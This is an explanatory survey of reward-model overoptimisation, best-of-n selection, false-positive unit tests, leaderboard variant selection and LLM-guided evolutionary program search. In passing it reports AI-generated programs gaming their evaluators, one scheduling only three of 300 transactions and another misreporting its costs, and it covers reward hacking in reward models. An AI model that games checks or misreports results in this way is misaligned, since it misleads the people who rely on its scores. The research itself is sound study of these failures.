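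KL divergence counts every change in the answers, including changes that don't affect the score. If a model starts half its answers with a greeting and training makes it start all of them that way, this adds log 2, or 0.69 nats. Ten independent changes of this kind would add 6.9 nats, more than picking the best of 1,000 answers adds, but wouldn't improve the score. Best-of-n shifts the answers only according to their scores, while reinforcement learning repeatedly updates the whole model and can introduce such changes along the way. A small, well-targeted change can also affect behaviour a lot while adding little KL divergence.

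Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reached a higher gold score. A penalty on KL divergence raised the proxy score for a given divergence but not the gold score, so it worked like stopping the training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

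The experiment's main weakness is that the gold model is itself a reward model with the same architecture as the proxies. The experiment measures the gap between two networks, but not any gap between the labels and what people want. People judging answers sometimes prefer one that only looks right, and selection can exploit that too.

Quality also rises and then falls when there is no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on people's comparisons. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to write summaries and used GPT-4 to judge the results. With loose limits on KL divergence, the models were often at their best after only a quarter of the training data. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted the win rates well,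 but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula. The existence of a peak is therefore more certain than which formula describes it.

### How far to optimise with a given amount of data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no clean formula for its effect. Aouad and colleagues give one in their bound, where gains grow as the square root of the smaller of K and log M. Here K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons.

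The data impose a limit because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the designer knows nothing about any others. If a fraction p of answers is relevant to a new question, even a perfect judge could choose only among about 2pM answers with known merits. The best of N normal draws averages roughly $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean, which is why the limit contains the square root of a logarithm. Aouad and colleagues also proved that some sets of comparisons come close to the limit, such as all pairs within a small group of answers.

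They then tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average gold score that any n achieved. They fitted four curves to these peaks, each with two free constants. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each curve explains, for best-of-n with the smallest proxy:

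| Growth of the peak gain | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Square root of log M | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| Square root of M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

About a third of the noisy labels differed from the exact ones. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They are much weaker evidence on whether growth follows log M or √(log M), because these two best-fitting curves are almost linear functions of each other over this range. But √(log M) fit significantly better with exact labels and the two larger proxies.

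Under the rule that K should grow in step with log pM, the n in best-of-n should grow in proportion to the number of comparisons, because K is close to log n − 1 for large n. The benefit is small. In the earlier example with 300,000 comparisons, ten times as much data would raise the limit on the gain only from about 4.2 standard deviations to about 4.7.

The rule gives the change in n but not a starting value, because nobody knows p for a real set of questions. A developer could find the best n once, by asking people to judge selected answers that played no part in training, and then use the rule to scale it as the data grow. Aouad and colleagues found their peaks with the gold model, which a developer would not have. They list tests with human preferences and with trained policies as future work.

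The theory also doesn't explain why quality falls after the peak. It assumes an ideal proxy that scores each answer at its expected true reward given the data, so an answer that nobody has compared with others gets an average score. Stronger selection on such a proxy eventually stops helping, but it never makes the expected result worse. Real reward models, however, often give high scores to unfamiliar answers.

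### Tests that accept wrong answers

Programmers usually check code with unit tests, which run it on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A unit test accepts or rejects each program instead of ranking it, so people often keep generating programs until one passes. If the test never accepts a wrong answer, as with a program that checks mathematical proofs, this is safe and more attempts can only help. But ordinary unit tests accept some faulty programs, which are called false positives.

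Suppose that on some task, 20% of the programs a model writes are correct, 5% are faulty but pass the tests, and 75% fail. Then 80% of the programs that pass are correct. More attempts make it more likely that at least one program passes, but they don't change that proportion. Choosing a program that passes therefore can't match a stronger model that gets the task right 85% of the time in one attempt.

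When tasks vary in difficulty, the proportion gets worse as n grows. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with 60% of attempts correct and 2% faulty but passing. The other half are hard, with 2% correct and 6% faulty but passing. In the last column of the table, a correct program counts as 1, a faulty one as −2 and no program as 0.

| Maximum attempts | Tasks with a correct program | Tasks with a faulty program | Average value |
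|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 4% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 43% | 7% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 52% | 14% | 0.24 |
| 20 | 59% | 32% | −0.06 |
| No limit | 61% | 39% | −0.17 |

The first attempts solve most of the easy tasks. Later attempts go almost entirely to hard tasks, where three out of four passing programs are faulty. Each attempt at a given task has the same chances as the one before.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the evaluator and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were correct. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A faulty solution converted decimals to whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

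Weaker models produced false positives more often. In many cases, a weak model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. Stroebl and colleagues assumed that a faulty program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good. Even ignoring the cost of computing, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they plotted. When they assumed faulty programs were harmful enough, it was best to make no attempts at all.

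These figures depend on the models and tests of 2024. False positives increased much more slowly for some model families than for others, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. A subset of tasks with poor tests caused much of the effect. The cap follows from probability and applies to any model, but better tests can raise it. Stroebl and colleagues did not study tests written by language models, which might also reject correct programs.

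Using an imperfect evaluator during the search can give worse results than using it only at the end. In mathematical problem solving, some methods score partial solutions and continue only those that score well. According to *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, this approach beats plain repeated sampling when there are few samples, but eventually does worse as the number grows. The experiments used two models with 7 billion parameters, and the effect appeared with both kinds of evaluator tested.

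### Remedies and their costs

Limiting n is the simplest remedy and reduces computation, but some good answers never appear. In the programming example, stopping after two attempts instead of 20 avoids most of the faulty programs but misses correct solutions to about 15% of the tasks. A developer also needs a held-out evaluation to choose the limit.

A second remedy, soft best-of-n, draws n answers and picks one at random, giving answer i a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$, where $r_i$ is its score. The developer chooses β, which is unrelated to the constant of the same name in the fitted curves. When β is 0, every answer has the same chance, and as β grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n.

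Suppose 99 good answers score 4 and one exploit scores 6. Ordinary best-of-n always returns the exploit. Soft selection returns it about 7% of the time with β = 1 and about 80% with β = 3. But if the answer that scores 6 is the best, soft selection with β = 1 misses it about 93% of the time.

Aminian and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter language model, using another language model to judge true quality. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. In their theory, the upper bound on loss is smaller for ordinary best-of-n when the reward model is exact and for a moderate β when it isn't, but a smaller upper bound doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

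Other remedies change the scores instead of the selection rule. A pessimistic evaluator lowers an answer's score when that score is uncertain. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Suppose three models score answer A at 4, 4 and 4, and answer B at 9, 3 and 1. B has the higher average, 4.3 against 4, but A ranks higher if the evaluator uses each answer's lowest score.

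Such an ensemble takes three times as much compute to run, and pessimistic scoring also penalises answers that are unusual but good. The ensemble also can't detect an error that all the models share. If all three learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all score a long, empty answer too highly. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues reported that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it.

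People can judge the unfamiliar answers from the optimised model, and a new reward model can learn from those judgements before optimisation continues. If k rounds of this cover the same total distance d as a single round, the formula from Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of βd log k, or about 1.4βd for four rounds. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The method also requires people to label new answers in each round.

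### Choosing among private models on a leaderboard

Developers can apply best-of-n to whole models as well as to single answers. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the same preference formula that reward models use. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the votes between them, excluding ties.

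Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies had tested many private variants of their models on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard and published only the best result. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

The optimizer's curse applies here too. If each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many variants the company tested.

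The size of the effect is disputed. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, objected to a claim that private testing could add more than 100 points. It said the figure came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread of ratings, not from Arena data. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expected this to fade as new users voted on the released model.

Arena's estimate implies a standard error of about 5 points. For a company to gain 100 points by choosing among 27 variants, the variants' ratings would need a standard deviation of about 50. Random error in the votes could explain very little of that spread, so most of the gain would come from choosing a variant that voters really preferred. Arena similarly argues that any non-trivial boost has to come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is useful.

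However, voters' preferences are still a proxy for quality, and fresh votes correct only the random error. A company that runs many private tests can also learn what Arena's users like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen on the live leaderboard. That is a fair reason to doubt the size of the effect, but the experiment still suggests that training on Arena data helps a model on questions of that kind.

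Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish all results permanently, including those for private variants, and to limit how many variants each company could test, for example to three at a time. Arena said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any company could submit variants, and that it published only the score of the model a company released. If a company had tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena planned to mark its model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

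Simon Willison wrote on his blog that Arena's first response missed the main problem, because a company could still pick the highest-scoring of dozens of variants and hide the other scores. The provisional mark would deal with lucky ratings, but readers would not know how many variants a company had tried, or how much better the winner was than the rest, unless the other scores were published.

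## Language models as the source of proposals, from 2023 to 2026

Best-of-n sampling draws every answer independently, but a search can also show the language model some of the best programs found so far and ask for a better one. The language model then supplies the changes in an evolutionary algorithm, and since 2023 searches of this kind have produced new results in mathematics. By late 2026 researchers had published several studies of how much of that success came from the evolutionary search and how much from a good language model.

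### Why random edits to code rarely help

Friedberg's machine did worse than pure chance at writing programs, which Minsky explained by saying that most small changes to a program either do nothing or have a large effect. Suppose an improvement needs changes in three places, and a random edit has one chance in 1,000 of getting each place right. A proposal that edits all three places then has one chance in a billion of succeeding. If the program crashes with only one or two of the changes in place, the changes can't be accumulated one at a time through selection either.

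Researchers in genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary computing that evolves programs, restrict the search to a list of allowed edits. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) points out that someone has to design this list for each problem, which takes knowledge of what a solution might look like. A language model has learned common patterns from a huge amount of human code, so its edits usually produce a program that at least runs, and it can make consistent changes in several places.

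*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that trains an image classifier. The language model's reply describes the network as small, increases it from three blocks of layers to six, and adds a penalty on large weights to the training method so that the bigger network generalises better. Turing had expected a human experimenter to provide this kind of diagnosis. In Minsky's terms, the language model provides a new heuristic connection. Two programs now count as neighbours if a programmer could plausibly rewrite one as the other, even if they differ in 50 lines.

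### FunSearch

Romera-Paredes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, built FunSearch, a system for problems where a computer can score a solution quickly. Its best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a collection of n-digit lists, using only the digits 0, 1 and 2, in which no three lists have digits that sum to a multiple of 3 in every position. For n = 2, the largest cap sets have four members, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. Mathematicians know the largest size only up to n = 6.

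FunSearch searches for the cap set indirectly, by changing only the function that assigns a priority to each list. People write the rest of the program, a short skeleton that builds a set greedily by repeatedly adding the highest-priority list that breaks no rule. At the start, the function gives every list the same priority. With this function, if the skeleton breaks ties in numerical order, it produces the 256 lists of eight digits that contain only 0s and 1s.

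A database holds the population of functions in several separate groups, called islands. Each round goes as follows:

1. Pick an island at random.
2. Pick two functions from it, favouring high scores and short code.
3. Write a prompt that contains the weaker function as version 0, the stronger one as version 1, and the first line of a version 2.
4. Have the language model complete version 2.
5. Run the whole program and score it by the size of the cap set. Discard it if it crashes, takes too long or breaks the rules.
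6. Add the new function to the same island.

To choose parents, FunSearch groups functions whose scores match on every test input, then picks a group with probability proportional to $e^{s/T}$, where s is the group's score and T is a temperature. Soft best-of-n uses the same rule, with β in place of 1/T. When T is 10, a group that scores 490 is 2.7 times as likely to supply a parent as one that scores 480. When T is 2, it is about 150 times as likely. T falls as the island fills up, then returns to its starting value, so the selection pressure rises and falls in cycles.

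Every four hours, FunSearch clears the half of its islands whose best functions score lowest and restarts each one with a copy of the best function from a surviving island. Between resets, a flawed function that scores well early can spread only within its own island, which limits the hitchhiking that slowed the genetic algorithm on the Royal Road problems.

FunSearch used about a million samples from a fairly small language model to find a cap set of 512 lists for n = 8, larger than any found before. Only four of 140 runs succeeded. At that rate, about 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success.

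A related search raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with n from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated the digits in a symmetrical way. They then restricted the search to symmetrical solutions, which raised the bound to 2.2202 and accounted for most of the total gain. The upper bound is 2.756, so the exact growth rate is still far from known. The researchers could read the program because it was only a few lines long, whereas the final solution written out in full is a list of more than 200,000 vectors.

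FunSearch also evolved a rule for packing items into as few bins as possible when they arrive one at a time. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. This can leave a small gap that no later item will fill. The evolved rule uses the fullest bin only when the fit is very tight, and otherwise picks one with more space to spare. On a held-out test with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and the evolved rule used 0.03% more. On a set of smaller standard problems, the improvement was smaller, from 5.81% to 5.30%.

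Romera-Paredes and colleagues thought their method suited problems with a fast evaluator, a score that shows degrees of improvement, and a skeleton with one part to evolve. They excluded mathematical proofs because it was unclear how to score a partial one.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's next system, AlphaEvolve, removed several of these limits in 2025. FunSearch changed one function of up to about 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines across a whole file, in any programming language. It can spend hours scoring one candidate, and it needs thousands of samples instead of millions because it uses stronger language models. Most proposals come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, chosen for speed, with occasional ones from the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro.

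The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

1. Take a parent program from the database, together with a few others as inspiration.
2. Write a prompt with these programs, their scores and outputs, and any background the user has provided, such as a research paper.
3. Ask a language model for edits, each consisting of a passage to find and the text to replace it with.
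4. Apply the edits to the parent to make a new program.
5. Score the new program on small, easy tests first, and go on to the expensive ones only if it does well.
6. Store the program and its results in the database, which combines islands with ideas from MAP-Elites.

A second language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as simplicity.

For many mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve evolves programs that search for a solution. The language model invents the search method, and ordinary computation carries it out. Each program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Programs selected early tend to be good at making large improvements from a poor start, and later ones at fine adjustments.

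AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices. The schoolbook method takes 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying his method twice gives 49 for 4×4 matrices. AlphaEvolve evolved a gradient-descent program that found a method that uses complex numbers and needs only 48. The evaluator rounded the solution to whole and half numbers and checked that it was exact, so numerical error could not produce a false success. The winning program had gone through 15 rounds of edits.

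Saving one multiplication matters only because the method also works on matrices whose entries are themselves blocks of numbers. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, applying it at all six levels of nested blocks takes about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method. That figure excludes the extra additions, which can cancel the gain in practice.

Novikov and colleagues called this the first improvement in 56 years for this setting. That claim is now doubtful, because Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic mention an earlier announcement of a similar result in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025). They also found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's method, which needs complex numbers, into one with only rational coefficients. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* followed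 in March 2026.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Five of these problems come up again in later comparisons:

- Circle packing: fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible.
- Heilbronn triangles: place 11 points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.
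- Kissing number: find as many equal spheres as possible that all touch a central one without overlapping, here in 11 dimensions.
- Sums and differences: find a set of whole numbers whose pairs give many more different differences than different sums.
- Erdős's minimum overlap: choose a function so that, however far someone shifts it, its overlap with its complement stays as small as possible.

The improvements were mostly small. The lower bound on the kissing number rose from 592 to 593, the sum of the radii rose by about 0.07%, and the Erdős bound changed only in the sixth decimal place. Mathematicians, including Terence Tao, had suggested most of the problems and advised on how to present them. Other searches have since found better solutions to several of these problems, including circle packing and the Erdős problem.

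At Google, AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to computers in data centres. If a job would use a fraction c of a machine's free processing power and m of its free memory, the machine's priority is

$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right)$$

A machine on which the job would use half of the processing power and half of the memory gets −3. A machine on which it would use 20% of the processing power and 80% of the memory gets −5.25, because the job would leave too little memory for later jobs to use the remaining processing power. The rule did well in simulations of recent workloads that had not been used in the search. Google then adopted it and found that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. An existing scheduler still decides which machines can run a job, so a bad rule could waste capacity but not make an invalid assignment.

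AlphaEvolve also made one type of calculation used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. It removed unnecessary bits from a circuit in a chip design, though Google's other design tools had independently found the same saving.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published on 7 May, is Google's own account of later uses of the system. It reports 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants from DNA sequencing, and quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs. In a power-grid problem, the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution rose from 14% to over 88%. A logistics company reportedly improved its routes by 10.4%, and Google's Spanner database now writes 20% less data to storage for each request. Google sells the system to businesses, and the post doesn't report costs or failed projects, or compare AlphaEvolve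 with a simpler search that used the same language models.

### Simple sampling as a rival

The 2025 paper includes one such comparison. In a version called "No evolution", the language model received the same starting program every time. Results were clearly worse for the same computing budget, on both matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. But the comparison covered only these two kinds of problem, with three runs per setting.

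*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, February 2026) made a broader comparison using two simple methods. Independent sampling is best-of-n sampling, with every program written from scratch. Conditioned sampling produces programs in generations of 20. After the first generation, each prompt contains three programs chosen at random from those in the previous generation that ran without errors, so a high score gives a program no advantage until the final choice.

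AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the main rival was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system built on the same idea. One of ShinkaEvolve's creators helped with the runs. Each method had $20 to spend on each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with language models from the same family and the same information in the prompt. Five of the nine went as follows:

| Problem | Better result | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
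|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number | higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |

Conditioned sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so the result on any single problem could easily change. For the kissing number problem, $20 was far from enough for any of the three methods.

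Gideoni and colleagues found that the set-up around a search could matter more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve reached its best score in all three runs with its usual prompt, which is full of expert hints about circle packing, but in only one of three with a plain prompt. Both simple methods did worse with ShinkaEvolve's hints, perhaps because the hints addressed mistakes that ShinkaEvolve tended to make.

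The way people state a problem also limits the score that a search can reach. In a problem from Fourier analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521 by choosing the coefficients of four polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight polynomials and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

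The two simple methods, independent sampling and conditioned sampling, also did well outside mathematics. On ten difficult scheduling and routing-type problems, with 50 programs per method, each beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine-learning competitions, conditioned sampling beat AIDE, a system designed for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling beat it on only two, even though both simple methods had an extra step for fixing programs that crashed.

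Another task was to design a chain of language-model calls that answers competition mathematics questions. All the searches suffered from the optimizer's curse. They chose chains based on 90 noisy trials, and the chosen chains' accuracy fell by more than 10% on new questions. Asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer worked better than any of the searches. Independent sampling matched a ten-answer vote only when the researchers retested its top candidates before choosing one.

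### Comparing searches at equal cost

Researchers usually compare these searches by the number of programs each one proposes. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, October 2026) argues that this count hides much of the computation. It recommends counting tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each typically a short word or part of one. An evolutionary prompt contains the program to improve and part of the database, both of which grow during the run, while a request for a fresh program contains only the task description.

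The analysis used logs from 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 runs for each method on each task. Each run consisted of 200 proposals, all generated with the language model gpt-5-mini. One proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, while one independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Thirty million tokens are therefore enough for about 1,000 proposals at 30,000 tokens each, or 6,000 independent samples at 5,000.

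Before comparing results, Oved and colleagues reran the winning programs to see what they did. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The winner scheduled only three, which the evaluator accepted, and scored five times as high as the best independent sample. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, because the search kept choosing them as parents. Removing the exploit cut evolution's lead on this pair from 406% to 2%. On Cloudcast, where the task was to send data cheaply between data centres, one winner had misreported its costs.

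The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from independent sampling, after this audit. Each range covers the three evolutionary methods. The last column uses Claude Haiku 4.5 for the two mathematical tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the other three.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal tokens | Equal tokens, different language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 |
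| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 |
| Serving language models (PRISM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 |

With gpt-5-mini and equal tokens, evolution beat sampling by at most 5% on 11 of the 15 pairs and did slightly worse on one. It led by 23 to 28% on the other three, all on Heilbronn triangles.

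Oved and colleagues conclude that the advantage of evolution is often an accounting artefact, but accounting plays a smaller part in their figures than this suggests. Once they had removed the exploits, 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5% at equal numbers of programs, and counting tokens instead of programs reduced the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Sampling gained little from its extra attempts because it had almost stopped improving. The final doubling of the number of samples raised its score by less than 4% on Cloudcast and less than 1.5% on every other task.

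The comparison also cut the evolutionary runs short, as the researchers warn. They had only 8,000 samples per task, so they compared the evolutionary runs only up to the number of tokens those samples had used, about a fifth of the runs' total. Evolution was still improving at that point, so its lead would probably have grown.

A lead of a few per cent can also matter more than it seems. In circle packing, 4% is nearly 60 times the margin by which AlphaEvolve beat the previous record. Sampling can save money when a researcher only wants a good packing, but probably not when the goal is a record.

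### Hill Sampling

If repeated editing is worth paying for, it may still not need a database, islands or a rule for choosing parents. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far. In each round, the language model writes N edited versions of the current program $x_t$, whose score is $r_t^*$. Let y be the highest-scoring version and r its score. Then

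$$(x_{t+1},\, r_{t+1}^*) = \begin{cases}(y,\, r) & \text{if } r \ge r_t^* \\ (x_t,\, r_t^*) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is hill climbing with many proposals per step, and it accepts ties, as the successful hill climber on the Royal Road did. With N = 512 and language models of 20 to 32 billion parameters, it gave these results:

| Problem | Better result | Hill Sampling | AlphaEvolve | Best earlier published result | Round in which Hill Sampling found its best |
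|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | higher | 2.635983085 | 2.635862756 | 2.635983077 | 14 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.380898 | 0.380923 | 0.380876 | 70 |
| Sums and differences | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1584 | 1.21 | 2 |

The circle-packing record beats the previous one only in the eighth decimal place, and an unpublished system had already reached almost the same score. But finding it took less than five hours on eight graphics processors and about 7,000 programs.

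On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues also tried adding features from more elaborate systems. They kept several good programs instead of one, added random or unusual ones, divided the population into groups, or showed the model the output of its program. None of these helped significantly, and most made the results worse. They ran these tests only on this problem, so a database of programs could still help on problems with worse local optima.

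The researchers also compared editing programs with changing the language model itself. Their evolution strategy used 64 perturbed copies of the model per update and scored each copy by the programs it wrote. On circle packing, this raised the programs' average score but lowered the best score. The search found better programs when the researchers set the learning rate to zero, so that the weights were perturbed but never updated. Repeated sampling from the unchanged model did better still, and Hill Sampling did best.

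An update may raise the average score but lower the best score by making the model's programs more alike. Suppose a model's programs have an average score of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 before training, and 0.6 and 0.05 after it. If the scores are normally distributed, the best of 1,000 programs falls from about 0.82 to about 0.76. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Beck and colleagues tried to keep the programs varied by raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, and the best score didn't improve significantly.

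### Where the studies disagree

Across these studies, a good language model with a simple search can often match an elaborate system. The results differ on how much repeated editing helps, partly because each study removes a different part of the evolutionary search. In the AlphaEvolve test and in Beck's repeated sampling, the model always edits the original program. In Oved's baseline, it starts from the task description each time. Gideoni's conditioned sampling shows the model earlier programs but ignores their scores, while Hill Sampling shows it only the best program. Nobody has yet compared all of these methods using the same language model and the same number of tokens.

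The studies conflict most directly over whether the model should see programs other than the best one. Conditioned sampling, using randomly chosen examples, equalled AlphaEvolve's score on Heilbronn triangles. But it did slightly worse than independent sampling on the Erdős problem, and Beck and colleagues found that adding random earlier programs to the best ones did worse than Hill Sampling. Always editing the best program may work well when successive edits can keep raising the score, while varied examples may help when further edits to that program can't improve it.

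Oved and colleagues attribute the size of evolution's lead mainly to the task, because editing helped on Heilbronn triangles with both models they tried. Their Cloudcast results contradict this as a general rule, since switching models there raised the lead from almost nothing to more than 50%. How much editing helps must also depend on how good the model's first attempts are.

Editing seems to help most when a good program can keep improving through many small steps that each raise the score, as with Heilbronn triangles. It also helps when a complete solution is too complicated to get right in one attempt. The matrix-multiplication program took 15 rounds of edits, and programs for the machine-learning competitions almost never ran correctly at first. Drawing fresh samples is more efficient when the first few hundred already come close to the best achievable score, as on PRISM with gpt-5-mini.

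Neither approach helps much when the search starts in the wrong place. For sums and differences, Hill Sampling's starting program considered only whole numbers below 250, although the range of the best known sets can reach into the millions. All the methods that Beck and colleagues tried on this problem got stuck at the same score, about 96% of AlphaEvolve's. After they removed the starting program, switched to another language model, and added a note to the prompt about what good sets look like, the score rose to 99%.

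## Evolution strategies applied to the weights of language models

Most searches that use a language model to write programs leave the model's weights unchanged. The same loop can change those weights if each candidate is a whole model. Until 2025, researchers generally thought this was hopeless for models with billions of parameters, because estimating a gradient from scores takes more computation as the number of parameters grows. For a model with 7 billion parameters, an estimate from 30 perturbations should have a correlation of about 0.007% with the true gradient. People who tried anyway perturbed only a small part of the model, such as a last layer with 325 parameters.

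### Thirty perturbations for billions of parameters

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, perturbed every weight and still got good results. Each update goes as follows:

1. Make 30 copies of the model and add independent normal noise to every weight, with a standard deviation σ of around 0.001.
2. Have each copy answer the training questions, always choosing its most likely next token, and score the answers.
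3. Subtract the average score of the 30 copies from each copy's score and divide by the standard deviation.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its adjusted score, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the original weights.

Zhang and colleagues had used 10,000 perturbations per update for a network about two thousand times smaller. The method needs much less memory than gradient descent because it only runs the model forwards and, like the 2017 method, stores random seeds instead of the noise.

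The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues compared the evolution strategy with two reinforcement-learning methods. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each question, and gradient descent makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. PPO is an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards. All the methods used the same number of training evaluations, and these were some of the accuracies:

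| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, 30 answers per question | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The evolution strategy did best on all seven models tested. It used the same settings throughout, while the settings for each reinforcement-learning run were tuned separately.

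Later tests have not reproduced a lead this large. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the Countdown test on the smallest Llama model. The evolution strategy scored 15.2%, close to the earlier figure, but GRPO scored 37.6%, nearly three times its earlier score. Over two models and four tasks, GRPO won seven of eight comparisons, six of them by about 4 points or less. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested a newer 4-billion-parameter model, and the evolution strategy won on all four tasks, by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The two methods therefore seem about equally accurate on short tasks of this kind, even though the evolution strategy was expected not to work at all.

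### Progress when every copy is worse

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that a model can keep improving even when all 30 copies score worse than the model they came from. This happened after an early phase of training a 7-billion-parameter model on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles. Hill climbing would have stopped at that point because it would have rejected every copy. The method therefore can't work by finding a few good copies among the 30 and moving towards them.

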